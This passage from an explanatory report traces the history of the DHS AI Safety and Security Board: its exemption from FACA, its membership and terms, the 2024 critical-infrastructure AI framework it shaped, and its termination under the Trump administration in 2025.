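Closed sessions under FACA would have met much, but not all, of this need. The Secretary can close a session only on listed grounds, which do not include sensitivity alone. A weakness shared by many companies, for example, might be neither classified nor any one company's confidential information. DHS would also have had to justify each closure in writing and review the committee's papers to decide what it could withhold. The exemption spared DHS that work and assured members before they spoke that FACA would not require disclosure.

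The drawback was that the exemption covered everything the Board did, including discussions that would not have helped an attacker. Several members had a financial stake in policy questions such as whether models should be closed or open-weight, or how much testing a developer owes its customers. The public had a strong interest in hearing executives argue about these questions, particularly because companies held most of the seats.

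After the Board's first meeting, Mayorkas described it at the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity event in San Francisco, GovCIO Media & Research reported. If FACA had applied, anyone could have checked his account against certified minutes, or at least against the written reasons for closing the meeting.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which Mayorkas had also exempted from FACA, offered a better compromise. DHS promised to publish that board's advice "whenever possible", with sensitive passages removed, and federal conflict-of-interest law applied to its outside members. The notice for the AI board contains no such promise, and the AI board's company members were exempt from that law. A similar promise would have protected the pipeline company's secret just as well and let outsiders judge whether the advice favoured the companies that helped write it.

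## What did the charter allow the Board to do, and how long did it last?

The Board's charter does not appear to be public, and DHS did not mention a charter in the notice announcing the Board's creation. The Board was exempt from FACA, so DHS did not have to file one with Congress. The notice is therefore the best public statement of the Board's terms.

The Board could have up to 35 members plus the Secretary, who chaired it but had no vote. The Secretary also chose a vice chair. Members and the vice chair served two-year terms, and the Secretary could reappoint them for up to two more, or six years in all. Members served "at the pleasure of the Secretary", so Mayorkas could dismiss any of them at any time. DHS set up the Board through its Office of Partnership and Engagement, which also had to keep the membership balanced.

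Mayorkas gave up little by having no vote, because he picked the members, ran their meetings and could ignore the advice they gave him. The notice contains no rules for voting, such as how many members had to be present or whether a minority could record its dissent. Company executives held 13 of the 22 founding seats, so under simple majority voting they could have adopted advice that every civil rights member opposed.

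The Board could discuss emerging risks, ways to reduce threats, and "guardrails" for operators' use of AI, and DHS left this list open-ended. DHS wanted advice that was "specific, actionable, timely, and strategic". But the Board's only duties were to submit information and advice to the Secretary. It could not inspect a power plant, demand documents from a company or issue rules.

### Whom did the Board advise?

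Biden and DHS described the Board's audience in three different ways.

| Document | Audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 30, 2023 | The Secretary and "the Federal Government's critical infrastructure community" | Security, resilience and incident response related to the use of AI in critical infrastructure |
| Press release, April 26, 2024 | The Secretary, the critical infrastructure community, other private companies and organisations, and the public | Safe and secure development and deployment of AI in critical infrastructure |
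| Establishment notice, April 29, 2024 | The Secretary | Security and resilience of critical infrastructure in its use of AI |

The notice carries more legal weight than the press release that SecurityInfoWatch reprinted, because section 871 required DHS to publish the notice. The notice is also narrower than the order, because it leaves out the other agencies that oversee infrastructure. The simplest reading that fits all three documents is that the Board would advise the Secretary, who would pass the advice on. The press release would then describe the people DHS hoped the advice would eventually reach.

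This arrangement let Mayorkas decide whether to publish the Board's recommendations. If he withheld one he disliked, outsiders could try to obtain it only through a FOIA request.

The press release also added the "development" of AI, which could include how OpenAI or Google builds a model, while the notice mentions only the use of AI. DHS followed the wider version in its main document drawing on the Board's work and included a full set of recommendations for AI developers.

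### From the first meeting to the framework

The Board first met on May 6, 2024, and Mayorkas described the discussion the next day at the RSA Conference. According to The Record's *Mayorkas*, members talked about the security of critical infrastructure and the civil rights implications of AI in DHS's own work. Several warned that AI could perpetuate implicit bias. The order's clause on the Board did not cover DHS's own use of AI, so the members went beyond their formal subject, and Mayorkas, the chair, seems to have welcomed it.

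The members also identified practical problems. Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* lists a lack of common approaches to deploying AI, flaws in physical security, and a reluctance to share information within industries. On the first problem, GovCIO Media & Research reported that Mayorkas told the conference the Board's membership also gave it a "very, very significant role" in bringing different countries' approaches into line.

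DHS had planned quarterly meetings, so the second would have been around August and the third around November. DHS did not have to announce the meetings, so it is hard to know how many took place.

On November 14, 2024, nine days after Trump won the presidential election, DHS published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* describes the framework as a response to the Board's finding that the organisations involved needed clear guidance. The framework divides these organisations into five groups: providers of cloud services and computing power, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. Mayorkas used the same five groups to describe the Board's membership.

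It is unclear how much of the text the Board wrote. Mayorkas spoke of "extensive collaboration", while Boak (2024), in *Homeland Security Department releases framework for using AI in critical infrastructure*, reported that DHS developed the guidelines "in consultation with" the Board. In its own statement, DHS called the framework a product "by and for" organisations at each layer of the AI supply chain. The Board clearly helped define the problem and shape the framework, and Mayorkas said that all 23 members supported the result, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

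### What the framework asked of each group

The framework sorts its recommendations into five areas: securing the places where AI is built and run, designing models and systems responsibly, managing data, deploying AI safely, and monitoring how it performs. The table gives examples from summaries by two law firms, Baker McKenzie (*Setting the standard*) and Alston & Bird.

| Group | Examples of what the framework recommends |
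|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet hardware and software suppliers, protect data centres, watch for unusual activity and give customers a clear way to report it |
| AI developers | Look for dangerous capabilities (in cybersecurity or biology, for example), test reliability, control access to models and support independent assessments |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Keep people involved in consequential decisions, train staff, plan for AI failures, have backup systems, and tell the public how they use AI |
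| Civil society | Help write standards, research AI safety and educate policymakers and the public |
| Public sector | Use AI responsibly in essential services, fund research, and advance standards through law and regulation |

If a city water utility wanted an AI system to control how much chlorine it adds, under the framework the cloud company would secure the computers that run the system. The developer would test the system under normal and unusual conditions and give the utility enough information to do its own risk assessment. The utility would decide when a person must approve a change in dose, and would include AI failures in its emergency plans. After an incident, it would test the system again and share what it learned. This division of labour is the framework's main contribution, because each company might otherwise assume that another had done the testing.

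The framework also ranks risks by the scale and severity of the harm. Baker McKenzie describes four levels. The lowest covers damage to a single facility or its local customers, and the second covers disruption across one sector. The third covers failures that spread between sectors, such as a cyber attack on information technology that cuts off other services. The highest covers nationally significant harm, including AI that gives major help to someone building a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This ranking helps an operator judge which failures would be worst, but not which are likely. GAO found that nearly all of the January sector assessments also lacked information about likelihood.

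The civil rights members seem to have influenced some of the content, such as the guidance that government bodies should avoid using AI in ways that produce discriminatory outcomes and should not fund discriminatory technologies. This guidance fits what members raised in May, but DHS already had its own civil rights commitments and might have included the passages anyway.

The critics' fears are harder to check. Thacker had worried about advice against open-weight models, but the summaries of the framework contain none. They mention a "risk-based approach" to controlling access to models, which a developer might find difficult to follow after releasing an open model. DHS itself was not hostile to such models. In October 2024 it reported that an open-source model had given its investigators useful flexibility in a trial of AI for summarising law enforcement reports.

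The worry that companies would get lenient terms has better support. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, noted that under the framework, developers should identify AI-generated content only where this is "technically feasible and commercially reasonable". Amodei praised the sections on testing models and securing developers' systems, and Anthropic was already advocating safety tests. Altman, Amodei, Wiley and Hewitt could all support the document, so it was unlikely to impose anything that a large AI company found intolerable.

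### Why nobody had to comply

DHS published the framework as voluntary guidance. The order's clause on binding rules applied to the April guidelines, a separate document, not to the framework.

Mayorkas presented the voluntary approach as a strength. He called the framework "descriptive and not prescriptive" because the technology was changing quickly, and he intended it to be a "living document", according to Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* (2024). He expected Board members to follow the guidelines in their own organisations and persuade others to do so, but there was no penalty for failing to. FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board* reported that he had spoken with individual companies about their work to implement the framework, but gave no examples of what they had changed.

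He also said that wide adoption could "ward off precipitous regulation". This seems to conflict with the framework's advice that governments should advance standards through law and regulation, though the two are compatible if he objected only to hasty laws. Still, a company listening to him could reasonably conclude that endorsing the framework was a way to avoid stricter rules, which is close to what critics of the Board's membership had predicted.

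The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, classifies AI that serves as a safety component in managing critical infrastructure as high-risk. Suppliers must meet legal requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight before selling it. However, the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

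### The two-year limit

Section 871(b), as codified in the U.S. Code, limits any advisory committee that the Secretary creates under the section to two years, unless the Secretary extends it in writing. Each extension must set an end date within two years of the decision, but the Secretary can grant any number of them. The Board would therefore have expired in late April 2026 unless Mayorkas or a successor had extended it.

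Because of this limit, a founding member could serve for six years only if successive Secretaries extended the Board at least twice. A new administration could also end the Board by letting it expire, but the Trump administration ended it before then.

### How did the Board end?

When reporters asked in November about the Board's future, Mayorkas said, "I certainly hope it persists", but acknowledged that the decision was Trump's. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). That same day, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. In his memo, he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*).

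Neither act abolished the Board. Biden's order directed Mayorkas to create it, but the legal power to do so came from section 871, and the notice cites both. Revoking the order removed the instruction but left that power in place. Trump's next order on AI directed White House officials to review actions taken under Biden's order, according to the Federal Register (2025), which suggests that those actions had not all lapsed on January 20.

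Huffman's memo removed the Board's members but did not end the Board. Under the notice, ending the Board would automatically end all appointments, but no rule ended the Board when its members' appointments ended. For the next 46 days, the Board legally consisted only of its chair, who could not vote.

Senator Gary Peters protested the dismissals in a January 29 letter to the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). He accepted that every President has a right to choose advisers, but he called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" because DHS had no replacements ready. He asked Noem to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified successors. His main example was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lost its members while investigating Salt Typhoon, a major hack of American telephone companies.

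Peters had a strong argument about the committees that Congress had required DHS to maintain. It did not apply to the AI board, which he included in an attached list of active committees but did not discuss in the letter. Mass dismissals also had a precedent. Mayorkas had fired the members of the Homeland Security Advisory Council and rebuilt it with new ones, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS secretary renews Homeland Security Advisory Council* notes.

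Noem terminated the Board and seven other bodies effective March 7, 2025. The Board had lasted 315 days. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), due to appear in the Federal Register on March 13, cited a February 19 order in which Trump gave three of his senior advisers 30 days to identify unnecessary federal bodies and committees, a deadline that had not passed when Noem acted.

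DHS called the eight bodies "discretionary", meaning that the department could choose whether to keep them. Peters had listed the Board as "Presidential", with Biden's order as its authority. His label was accurate while the order was in force, because the order required Mayorkas to have a Board. But Trump had revoked the order before Peters sent his letter, so the Secretary could by then choose whether to keep the Board. The revocation did not itself end the Board, but it made it easier for Noem to end it.

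DHS said that Noem was terminating the bodies under both FACA and section 871, although Mayorkas had exempted the Board from FACA. DHS most likely wrote one notice for all eight bodies and cited every law that might apply to any of them. The mistake, if it was one, probably made no legal difference, because the Secretary's power to create committees under section 871 implies a power to close them.

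DHS gave no reason specific to the Board, writing only that ending the eight bodies was in the department's "best interest". *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) quotes a statement describing them as committees that had fulfilled their purpose. That description is hard to accept for a Board that DHS had expected to meet every quarter and whose main product was supposed to change with the technology. Noem did keep at least one other committee based on section 871, the Homeland Security Advisory Council. She renewed it two days before the Board ended, cutting its maximum size from 40 members to 35.

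The Board appears to have no direct successor as of late 2026. Noem also closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Technology executives still advise the President through the White House technology council, but it covers much more than infrastructure. The White House also has an AI task force, but it does not include CISA, the agency responsible for noticing when a failure in one sector could spread to another. CISA does its own AI security work under Trump's June 2026 order, and the Sector Risk Management Agencies still deal with their own industries.
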